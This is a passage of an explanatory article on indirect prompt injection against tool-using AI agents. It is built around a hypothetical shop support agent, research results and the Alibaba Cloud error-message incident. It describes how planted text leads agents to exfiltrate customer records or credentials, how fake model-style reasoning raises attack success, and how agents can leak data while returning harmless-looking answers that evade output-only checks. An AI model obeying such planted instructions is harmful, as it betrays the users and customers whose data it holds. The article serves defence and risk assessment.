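# Agent loops and injection risk: how tool outputs and autonomous action expose data to theft

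## What an agent loop is and how planted text can steal data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions it can call to read information or to act. It might open a web page, search a database, edit a file or send an email. The agent works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action until it has finished the task, often with nobody checking.

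The loop creates a security problem because much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write instructions into a web page, an email or a form. If the model acts on those instructions, the agent may collect private data and send it to the person who planted them. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defense against it.

### One task in four turns

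A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. All the text it is given at that point is its context. In a business assistant, the context usually starts with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant (the operator). The user's request comes next, then a record of whatever has happened since.

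A model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *How tool use works*, explains that the model uses a tool by writing a structured request, or tool call, that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the operation and adds the result, or tool output, to the conversation. The software that runs the calls, and can refuse to run them, is the harness. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

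A hypothetical online shop that sells bicycle parts has a support assistant with four tools. It can read support tickets, which anyone can file through a form on the shop's website. It can look up customer records, with names, addresses, phone numbers and past orders. It can fetch web pages, and it can send email from the shop's address to any recipient. Every new ticket starts a run, and no employee reads the emails before they go out. A customer files a ticket asking what has happened to a wheel ordered nine days ago, and includes the courier's tracking link.

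1. The context holds the shop's system prompt, descriptions of the four tools and a notice that a ticket has arrived. The model calls the ticket tool. The harness runs the call and adds the text of the ticket to the context.
2. The model now has the customer's question in front of it. It calls the record lookup with the customer's email address and the fetch tool with the tracking link. The harness runs both and adds the record and the courier's page.
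3. According to the courier's page, the parcel is waiting at a depot for a corrected house number. The model calls the email tool with the customer's address and a message explaining this. The harness sends the email and adds a confirmation.
4. The model produces a one-line note that it has answered the ticket, with no tool call. The loop ends.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts turns in the same way. In its example, which also takes four turns, a coding agent runs a set of tests, reads two files, makes an edit and reruns the tests, then reports. The program that started the agent does not get control back between turns. Anthropic's toolkit does not limit the number of turns unless the developer sets a cap, and a complex job can chain dozens of calls. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the shop's assistant before it sent anything.

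The agent emailed this customer about a house number because of a ticket the customer wrote and a page the courier wrote, without anyone at the shop deciding to send the email. An agent is useful because each tool output shapes its next step, but this also gives whoever wrote a tool output some influence over what the agent does.

### Instructions inside the data

Suppose a ticket contains an ordinary question followed by a paragraph telling the assistant to gather other customers' records and email them to an outside address. From the second turn on, that paragraph is in the context along with the shop's system prompt. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call this context flattening in *Silent Egress*. The harness puts outside text in the same sequence as the operator's and user's instructions, and the model has only a limited ability to give them different authority. The paragraph could instead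 be on the tracking page and arrive a turn later. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tests the effect of this position by varying which tool output in a sequence carries the planted text.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples of this weakness in which the language model GPT-3, told to translate a passage into French, obeyed a command inside the passage instead. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling it prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program inserts a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database executes. Willison does not claim to have discovered the weakness, and Willison (2025) credits the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with using the name four months earlier.

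Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never executes the data. In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for the material to work on. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way current models are built. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise genuine instructions, or can mark outside material as data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. David C concludes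 that prompt injection may never be largely eliminated as SQL injection was, and that designers should plan to limit the damage.

A model does not always obey planted text. Willison wrote in mid-2025 that there was "a very good chance" a model would carry out a planted request, but recent models do so much less often. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports a July 2026 test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three new Claude models running with an automated check on their actions. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that he doubts any such check could catch. It is reasonable to treat obedience to planted text as a rate that differs between models and between attacks, and that may be very low without being zero.

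### Direct, indirect, and what injection is not

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person typing. This is direct injection, and the person who does it is usually tampering with their own session. In indirect injection, the attacker never touches the system, but writes instructions into something the model will later retrieve for somebody else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. The text can sit on a web page that a search is likely to turn up, or the attacker can deliver it, for instance by emailing a person whose assistant reads the mail. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications they built around GPT-4. They also described, as a possibility, a personal assistant that reads emails, has access to personal data and sends emails, which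 is essentially the same as the bicycle shop's assistant.

Jailbreaking is a separate problem, in which a user talks a model out of the restrictions its maker trained into it, for example to get a weapon recipe. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" for this, and he has since argued that the confusion does harm, because a developer who thinks injection is about embarrassing answers will decide that it is the model vendor's problem. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to protect the shop, because the theft uses only actions the assistant is meant to perform, such as looking up a record and sending an email. They are wrong here because an attacker requested them.

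### A chatbot answers, an agent acts

If the shop had no agent, only an employee who pastes tickets into a chatbot without tools, the planted paragraph might still sway the model. The employee would see an odd reply, perhaps a suggestion to email some records to an unfamiliar address, but no email would go out unless the employee sent it. With a plain chatbot, a person usually has to act before planted text can do harm. There are still risks, because a persuasive reply can fool its reader, and some chat windows have leaked data merely by loading an image whose address the model wrote.

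The agent sends the email in the third turn, but an employee will probably look only at the note from the fourth. Lan and colleagues tested this gap by putting sensitive data in the context of a web-reading agent, asking it to summarise a page with instructions planted in it, and recording the network traffic. The agent could send the data to the researchers' server and still return a harmless-looking summary, and 95% of the successful attacks got past safety checks that examined only the answer. The agent ran on a small open model, far weaker than those of late 2026, so we can't infer much about current systems from the number of successful attacks. But whatever the model, someone who checks only the agent's final message doesn't see the actions that send data out.

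### The three conditions

An injected instruction does not by itself steal anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that an agent must combine before an attacker can use it for theft:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have written or changed;
- an outbound channel, meaning any action of the agent, or of the software showing its output, that can carry data outside.

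Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is exfiltration. The shop's assistant meets all three conditions with four unremarkable tools.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Some, if customers include it | Yes, anyone can file one | No |
| Look up customer records | Yes | Partly, since customers type in their own details | No |
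| Fetch web pages | No | Yes | Yes, since a requested web address can itself carry data |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |

Willison (2025) stresses in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that removing any one condition prevents the theft. If the assistant could not open customer records, a hijacked run could still send an email, but the email would contain little worth stealing beyond the ticket the attacker wrote. If the assistant read only text from the shop's own staff, an outsider would have no way to reach the model. If it could not send email or fetch web pages, and its displayed notes loaded nothing from outside, it could gather every record in the database without any of them reaching the attacker.

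The outbound channel is usually the easiest to cut. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests but also removes some useful features. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes the setting and quotes the company's warning that planted text can still enter, for example through an uploaded file, and spoil an answer.

The three conditions apply only to data theft. If an agent can delete orders or issue refunds, planted text can cause damage through those tools even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

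### How likely a theft is

Ticking off three conditions establishes whether theft is possible. Most useful agents will fail that test, so the shop also needs to know how likely a theft is and which part of the system to change. For one planted text, the chain of events is:

P(theft) = P(planted text is read) × P(followed, if read) × P(not stopped, if followed) × P(data gets out, if not stopped)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying the factors is valid. The first factor is 1 for a malicious ticket, because the assistant opens every ticket. For a web page, it depends on whether the agent fetches the page. The second depends on the model and the wording of the text. The third depends on whether a person or an automated check refuses the proposed action. The fourth depends on what data the agent can reach and whether an open channel leads out. Removing one of the three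 conditions sets the first or last factor to zero. The middle two rarely reach zero, and someone has to measure them.

Researchers have begun to break these attacks into steps in a similar way. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) separates reading the planted text from following it. The experiment replays a recorded run exactly, up to the first step at which the planted text is in the context, then lets the agent continue from there many times. The continuations differ only in what the model happens to generate, so the share that ends in compliance gives the chance that the agent follows the text once it has read it, in that one situation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) examines 21 whole incidents and finds that attacks have grown from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five.

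As an invented example, suppose the assistant reads every ticket, follows a planted one 5% of the time, gets past the shop's checks in half of those cases, and then succeeds in sending the data 80% of the time. Each planted ticket has a 2% chance of success. But filing tickets is free, and after a hundred independent tries the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This is why Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

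A real attacker would do better than a hundred blind repetitions by working on all four factors at once. The same ticket can use wording that the model tends to accept, ask for something that looks like routine support work to whoever checks it, and aim for whichever channel the shop left open. Measuring the factors separately can therefore underestimate the risk. Suppose the model follows blunt and plausible-looking tickets equally often, 10% of the time, but the check misses 10% of the actions that result from blunt tickets and 90% of those from plausible ones. A tester who tries equal numbers of both finds that the check misses half of the actions, multiplies that by 10%, and reports that 5% of planted tickets get past the check. If the attacker sends only plausible tickets, 9% get past it.

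## Listing what the agent reads and who can write to it

The first step in judging an agent's exposure is to list everything that can enter its context. For each tool, the list should include what the tool returns, who could have written any part of the output, and whether the agent reads it without being asked.

Identifying who wrote a text needs the most care, because the software that delivers it is seldom its author. The bicycle shop's record lookup queries the shop's own database, which only staff can log in to. But a customer record may include a delivery note that the customer typed at the checkout, so the list should include "any customer" as a possible author, even though the database is internal. Where several people have written parts of one tool output, it makes sense to rate the whole output by the least trusted of them, since the model can't reliably give the parts different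 authority.

The first factor in the chain that leads to a theft is the chance that the agent reads the planted text, which is higher for text it reads unasked. The assistant opens every ticket but fetches only some web pages. However, an attacker who controls a page can bring the agent to it by submitting a ticket that contains a link.

### Web pages, messages and documents

A tool that fetches a web page may return text that a visitor never sees, including comments in the page's code, metadata for search engines, and headers, which are technical lines that a server sends before the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections, a total that includes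 finds from two services that scan internet-connected machines. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and styling such as tiny or low-contrast text hid many of the others. An employee who checks a page by opening it in a browser will probably not notice an injection.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Contributors of material such as job advertisements and marketplace listings wrote 17.6%, and people leaving comments or posts wrote 1.8%. A page can therefore contain an injection even if strangers can't post on it, so the site's owner belongs on the list of possible authors.

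The format in which a tool returns a page also affects injection risk. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections, supplied in four formats. Smaller models complied with the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format kept the page's structure, probably because the model could still tell that a sentence came from a comment or a metadata field. A developer who strips pages down to plain text to save tokens may be removing that cue.

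Anyone who knows the address can send an email, and anyone who can open the form can submit a ticket. The sender also controls the display name, subject line and attachments, which are easy to forget. A reply from a trusted colleague may also quote an outsider's message underneath.

A shared document can contain text from anyone with permission to edit it and from anyone whose writing an editor has pasted in. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites job applicants who hid instructions in their CVs to sway automated screening, and academics who did the same in papers to get favourable reviews. Neither group had to break into anything, because the recipients had asked for the documents.

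### Code, logs and screenshots

A coding agent reads from many more places than the shop's assistant does. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes twelve kinds of input that an agent encounters while working in a terminal. They include file contents, configuration settings, repository metadata, logs, error messages, the output of commands and builds, and files that the agent generated earlier in the same task. A file name can also carry an instruction.

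In an open-source project, anyone whose contribution the maintainers have accepted can write text that the agent reads, and if the agent reads bug reports, anyone can. The developers of every software package the agent installs can too, because installation scripts print text to the terminal and that text goes into the agent's context.

Logs consist largely of what outsiders have sent, though they look internal. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, Freestone (2026) describes an attack, since patched, in which researchers reached the AI assistant of Grafana, a monitoring product, through text in web addresses that Grafana had logged.

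Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, so they read whatever is on the screen, including advertisements, notifications and other people's chat messages. A filter that searches tool outputs for suspicious text will miss words that exist only as pixels. Unit 42 published an article with images of real injections and put a notice at the top instructing AI agents not to extract text from the images.

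### Tool descriptions, memory and other agents

Some text enters the context before the model calls any tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside services. A service provider runs an MCP server, which returns a list of its tools when the harness connects. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. The harness typically puts this list into the context to tell the model which tools it can call.

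Whoever runs the server therefore writes part of the agent's context. The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so a sentence planted in one can be about another supplier's tool. If the shop replaced its own email tool with one from an outside MCP server, it would have to add two entries to its list, one for the tool's results and one for its description. The supplier could also change the description after the shop's developer had approved it. A harness can store the approved version and refuse a changed one until somebody has read it.

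Users of some agents also install "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports a warning about the open-source agent OpenClaw from CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team. Attackers can upload malicious skills to public repositories, CNCERT warned, and these can run commands or install malware. It advised people to download skills only from trusted channels and to turn off automatic updates. The advice on updates applies equally to tool descriptions, since an update can change a description after someone has reviewed it.

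Stored memory, the notes an agent saves for later runs, can carry an injection from one session into another. Its possible authors therefore include everyone whose text the agent had read when it saved the note. The same applies to reports from other agents. If the shop set up a second agent to research products online and pass summaries to the support assistant, the owners of the pages it read would be possible authors of those summaries. A summary may omit the planted sentence, or may repeat it in the second agent's words with no sign of its source.

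### The Alibaba Cloud error messages

Error messages are easy to leave off the list because nobody requests them. An agent is usually right to follow the advice in them, for example by correcting a date when the error message gives the required format. Some vendors now write errors for agents. According to Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* documentation, recent versions of the company's command-line tool detect common agent environments and return structured errors that include the cause of the failure and the next step.

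Alibaba Cloud is a Chinese cloud computing provider, and its command-line tool lets customers, or their agents, manage servers and databases by typing commands. On 1 December 2026 a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that the tool had begun returning something else. After about an hour of normal use, his calls to the compute, database, billing and identity services started to fail, while one route to stored files kept working. As The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) recounts, some of the failed calls returned a 7,153-byte block of English text with a request addressed to the agent. The agent was to collect and send back:

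- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the user's code commits;
- its public IP address and, if it ran in a cloud, the provider, region and instance;
- which agent and model it was, looked up in the computer's configuration files and environment variables;
- the location of the repository that held the project's code;
- its current task, its operating instructions and limits, and a list of its permitted tools.

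The developer's queries needed none of this. He sent nothing and never contacted the address given in the text.

He then tried to find out where the text came from. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the digital credential that identifies its operator. The certificate was valid and belonged to the provider, and he found nothing on his Mac that could have altered the traffic. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that he was using version 3.3.4 of the tool. He got the same response from a general-purpose program when he copied the tool's exact identifying string, but ordinary responses when he changed the version number or system architecture in that string. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own service, although they were run on one person's machine and another forum user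 could not reproduce the behaviour.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed the main point in a statement on the social network Weibo on 2 December. It said frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a risk-control policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment where the task was running. The company wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and said it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such countermeasures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

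The explanation doesn't fully account for the case, because the developer got the text back from a single request rather than a high rate of calls, though his earlier hour of use may have affected his account. The automatic agent detection described in the company's documentation doesn't explain it either, since it requires version 3.5.0 or later. There is no evidence that any agent returned the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

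The agent was vulnerable because it tended to act on error messages and had access to a terminal. An agent that can run any command on a developer's computer often meets all three conditions through the terminal alone, because it can read local files, receive text from outside and connect to other machines. Alibaba Cloud has promised a change that would remove one source of such text, although The Hacker News found it unclear whether the change is complete. Any agent set up the same way remains vulnerable, whichever provider the error comes from.

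A valid certificate shows which company's servers sent a text, but not whether following the text is in the interest of the person whose agent reads it. The developer had chosen Alibaba Cloud as a supplier, and it still wanted something from his agent that he had not agreed to give. The list should therefore count even reputable suppliers as outside authors. The agent can take the error as information that the provider has blocked the call without accepting the provider's authority to ask for the contents of configuration files. Similarly, the shop's assistant can sensibly believe the courier about where a parcel is, but it shouldn't let the courier's page determine which records it opens.

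### What INFUSE found about the different inputs

Knowing which of these inputs are the most dangerous would let the shop deal with those first. INFUSE, which appeared in October 2026, comes closest to measuring this. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 40 tasks for an agent in a terminal, such as fixing bugs, setting up software and writing documentation, and combined them with 56 attacks. Eleven of the attacks aimed to steal data, and the rest aimed at such things as corrupting files or gaining extra privileges. For each run, they planted text in a file, a file name, a configuration file, command output or an archive that the task would lead the agent to read. They tested 19 models in 26,220 runs without any added defense.

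Averaged over the models, the agent acted on the planted text in 19.6% of runs according to a model used as a judge, and in 15.4% according to a stricter automatic check for concrete evidence such as a changed credential. The judged rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is weak evidence of resistance because its runs often hit a spending limit before they finished. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 acted on planted text in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%.

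Agents obeyed the planted text in 51.6% of runs on a technical writing task but in only 4.6% on an image processing task. They also obeyed it in 49.1% of runs on one security task and 36.5% on another, so a security-related assignment evidently didn't always make them more suspicious. In all five of the high-rate tasks that the researchers examined, the assignment told the agent to read certain material, the agent explored before acting, and the planted text was plausible in its setting.

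Nguyen and colleagues give success rates by model, task and type of harm but not by input, so their results don't rank the inputs. The benchmark does record which kind of input carried each planted text. They also chose the five tasks after seeing the high rates and did not compare them with tasks where attacks mostly failed, so they describe the features those tasks share without claiming that the features caused the high rates. These results don't justify removing command output or file names from the list.

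The individual runs are more informative about why some planted text works. In one, the output of the agent's first command included text posing as an access review that the agent had to complete before changing any cryptographic code. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, read a file of cloud credentials it didn't need, copied them into the project's files, and went back to its task. GPT-5 also often treated planted instructions as a legitimate prerequisite. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so most of them would have looked successful to the user. It therefore seems likely that planted text works best in places that normally contain instructions, such as setup guides and error messages. Support tickets normally contain instructions too, since nearly every customer who writes one is asking the shop to do something.

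These numbers may not carry over to other settings. The attacks were fixed, so a determined attacker might do better. Human reviewers who read a sample of 219 runs found somewhat more compromises than the judge had, which suggests that 19.6% is a little low. On the other hand, the models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, and the bare harness let the agent run any command. The researchers took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in this harness and replayed them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again, so the software around the model accounted for much of the risk.

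The list of inputs can also support a simple defense. Nguyen and colleagues tested two defenses on a subset of attacks and tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 58.2% of the time. Wrapping every tool output in markers naming its source, followed by a warning not to obey the output, lowered the rate by 32.5 percentage points. Repeating an instruction to follow only the user's original task after every output lowered it by 43.9 points, to 14.3%. The shop couldn't rely on either defense alone, because some attacks still succeeded and no attacker in the experiment was trying to get around the defenses.

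### How often attackers really try

The laboratory rates apply to cases where somebody has already planted a text. In 2026, several security teams searched the live web for such texts.

In results published on 23 April 2026, Google's threat intelligence researchers searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to sort the matches by intent, and reviewed what remained by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, notes asking AI assistants to add context to their summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away. Some contained commands to delete the files on the reader's computer. Google found only a small number aimed at stealing data, and these were crude. The one it published as an example looks like a site owner's experiment.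 Malicious injections rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 editions of the archive, but Google gives no absolute figures, so the increase could be from a very small base.

Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are rare on the public web. The 12,075 they confirmed in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Most were not attempts at theft. Of the full 15,387, roughly 4,000 were used to protect a site's content, 3,000 to detect AI bots and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common wording was a request for random numbers.

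The average of one page in 124,000 is a poor estimate of any particular agent's exposure, because the injections were concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts. An agent that keeps returning to the same few courier sites will probably never encounter one. But if one of those couriers starts putting injections on its pages, the agent may encounter one on every visit.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten verified cases from live websites, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of them. One was a false notice that the copyright owner had forbidden AI to answer questions about the page, and another was an instruction to credit a particular consultant. Others were attempts to make an agent delete files, reveal a secret key or pay $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint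 researcher Mayur Sewani concluded from the detailed payment steps that whoever wrote the PayPal payload meant it for real use, not just as a probe. That is a reasonable reading, but the magazine mentions no agent that paid.

Unit 42 used the strongest language, writing that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique. Its researchers counted 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing injections on live sites and ranked the attackers' aims from low to critical severity. The ranking reflects the harm an injection could do if it worked, because the researchers had little way to tell whether it did. Their main example, first reported in December 2025, was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained hidden text meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against an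 advertisement checker in actual use.

By August 2026, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. This fits Google's expectation in April that attacks would grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. The report is evidence of preparation, but it adds no confirmed cases of theft.

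Google's post describes texts that could manipulate an AI system if it read and obeyed them, but it identifies no system that did. The post therefore doesn't support the claim by Freestone, an executive at the security vendor Kiteworks, that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "executed against production AI systems" that resulted in data theft.

The shop can't conclude from this that thefts don't happen. Scanning web pages can reveal planted instructions, but not which agents followed them. A victim may not notice either, since an agent can send data out and still return a harmless-looking answer, as Lan and colleagues showed. The searches also relied on stock phrases, which makes crude attempts easier to find. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI warned in March 2026 that attacks were beginning to include elements of social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on people.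 A planted text that reads like a routine request contains no stock phrase to search for, so the search method may partly explain the low sophistication that Google reported.

Most importantly, none of these teams could see the tickets, emails and shared files that companies receive in private. The public evidence suggests that a random web page is unlikely to contain a serious attempt at theft, but the shop can learn very little from it about its ticket queue. An attacker who wants the shop's customer records can use the form on its site instead of waiting for its assistant to visit a web page. The shop could search its old tickets for text addressed to an AI system, which would take an afternoon, but finding nothing would rule out only clumsy attempts.

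### The support assistant's inputs

The table gives the shop's list. It has no rows for memory or other agents because the assistant keeps no memory between tickets and works with no other agents. The shop would have to add those rows if either changed. Only the system prompt and the tool descriptions come entirely from the shop. The ticket needs attention first, because anyone can write one and the assistant always reads it. The customer record comes next, because its text looks like the shop's own data.

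| Input | What enters the context | Who could have written part of it | Read without anyone asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Standing instructions, and the names and uses of the four tools | The shop's developer; also a supplier, if the shop adds a tool from an outside MCP server | Yes, in every run |
| Ticket | Message, subject line, sender's name, any attached photos | Anyone who can open the form | Yes, each new ticket starts a run |
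| Customer record | Name, address, phone number, delivery notes, past orders | The customer, for every field typed at the checkout; shop staff | No, but answering most tickets requires it |
| Web page | Visible text, and hidden text or metadata if the fetch tool keeps them | The site's operator, anyone who can post there, suppliers of embedded content | No, but a ticket can contain the link |
| Email result | A confirmation, or the reason for a rejection | The shop's email provider; the operator of the recipient's mail server, if the tool passes on its reply | Yes, after every email |
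| Error message | The reason a call failed, sometimes with a suggested next step | Whoever runs the service that failed; anyone whose text the error repeats | Yes, whenever a call fails |

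## How planted text redirects the loop

Suppose a ticket about a late parcel contains a planted request to send other customers' records to an outside address. If the bicycle shop's assistant obeys, the run looks much like an ordinary one.

1. The ticket tool returns the ticket, and the harness adds it to the context, including the planted paragraph.
2. The model looks up the customer named in the ticket, as it should, and then several other customers.
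3. The model emails the first customer about the parcel and emails the other records to the outside address.
4. The model produces its one-line note that it has answered the ticket.

The attack requires only a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text and a loop that gives it enough turns to carry them out.

### Why a model obeys a tool output

The text that reaches the model is a single sequence, in which short markers called role labels separate the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own reasoning, its answers and tool outputs. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers intend the labels to convey authority as well as origin. The system prompt should outrank the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. However, a label is only a few tokens in the same sequence, and it has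 only as much effect as the model has learned to give it.

Ye and colleagues argue that this effect is surprisingly small. They say a model identifies the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, so text that sounds like the user gets the user's authority wherever it came from. They call this role confusion.

Researchers put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the labels affected that activity. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning, on average. The average was 83% with no labels and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The style of the text produced the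 same internal signal as the label, and outweighed a label that contradicted it.

A planted request in a web page has a similar mismatch, because it is worded like a user's message but labelled as tool output. Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' messages in a sample of 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the classifier still rated these messages 76% to 88% likely to be the user's words and at most 20% likely to be tool output.

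The researchers also attacked working agents. Each agent could run commands on a computer that held a file of secrets, and its task was to summarise a web page in which the researchers had planted a request to upload that file. When the request only posed as the user's, it succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the researchers added fake reasoning that imitated the model's own and concluded that it should upload the file, success rose to between 56% and 70% on all the models. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd reasoning worked about as well as plausible reasoning. Rewording the reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style, while keeping the argument, cut success from 61% to 10%.

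Another experiment tested whether the classifier's ratings could predict thefts. The researchers wrote 212 ways of presenting one fixed request, some of which labeled it as coming from the user, and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the model's internal activity marked the request as the user's words. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

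This is good evidence that the two are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A presentation that makes a request sound like the user's may also make it more persuasive in other ways. The link held when the researchers controlled for the role each presentation claimed, but that rules out only the simplest alternative explanation. They also ran the classifier only on models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, which gave the labels little weight. The largest models of late 2026 may give them more. The finding is still worrying for the shop because support tickets are requests written by customers, so a planted request in a ticket doesn't need to imitate an unusual style.

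### What training a model to rank its sources changes

Model developers already try to fix this. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output, so the model follows the higher source when two conflict. Such training probably partly explains why Ye and colleagues measured success rates of only 0% to 2% for plain injections, and it may also have helped the newer Claude models resist injections in the Trajectory Labs test.

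The training only adjusts how likely the model is to respond correctly to the labels, which still reach it as tokens, like the rest of the text.

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist a planted request. It could recognise that the text is a tool output and ignore any command in it, which would work even against unfamiliar wording. Or it could recognise a familiar kind of attack, such as a request for a password file, which would work only until someone found a new kind. They conclude that current models mostly do the second. They support this with their own experiments and with 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which human testers routinely broke models that had near-perfect scores on standard tests. They also cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged.

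Learning to recognise attacks also makes a model less useful, because a model that treats anything resembling an upload as suspect must treat the user's genuine uploads the same way. The shop's assistant emails customers their own order details all day, so a model that refused to email personal data would be useless there. A model that didn't refuse outright would have to decide each case from the text it was given.

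Position matters as well as style. By the classifier's measure, tokens further into the system prompt registered less as system text, and inserting extra system labels made no difference. A rule about customer privacy at the end of a long system prompt may therefore carry less weight than the shop's developer expects. It makes sense to treat the ranking as a way to reduce how often the model follows planted text, and to put any limit that must always hold into the harness.

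### What repetition adds

In an agent loop, planted text goes on affecting each step that comes after it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the agent's choice at step t as

A_t ~ π(· | T, A_1 … A_(t−1), O_1 … O_(t−1))

Here T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's earlier actions, the O's are the tool outputs, and π is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. The symbol ~ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities. An attacker who controls a single O changes the context for that step and all later ones. Even if the model ignores the planted paragraph at the second turn, the paragraph is still in the context at the third.

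The model's next step also depends on its own earlier actions. Once it has looked up a customer it had no reason to look up, the record includes that call, labeled as the model's own output. Ye and colleagues describe that label as a signal for the model to trust what it has written and continue. A hijacked first step probably makes the second easier to hijack, though none of their experiments tests this directly.

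Because the steps are separate, an attacker can split a theft across them, with the agent reading the records in one turn and sending them in a later one. Looking up a customer and sending an email are both normal actions, so a check that examines each call without the history may find nothing wrong with either.

The loop also increases exposure, because an agent may read dozens of texts to finish one task. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in one web page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that read fifty random pages would have about one chance in 2,500 of meeting an injection. The rate no longer applies once the agent follows a link in a planted ticket, because the attacker then also supplies the next tool output.

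### How far into the task the text sits

Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* measured how the position of a planted request affects an attack's success. It used 20 scenarios, such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report, each solvable with a sequence of three tools. In each trial, one tool's output contained a planted request, for instance to send the data to an outside address or delete a file. Rashidi varied the request's position from the first output to the fifth, and counted an attack as successful when the attacker's target appeared in the arguments of a real action.

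The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, did what the attacker wanted in 60% of runs when the request was in the first tool output, and never when it was in the fourth or fifth. The table separates the runs in which the agent reached the planted text from those in which it finished before reaching it. The last column gives the attack's success rate among the runs that reached the text.

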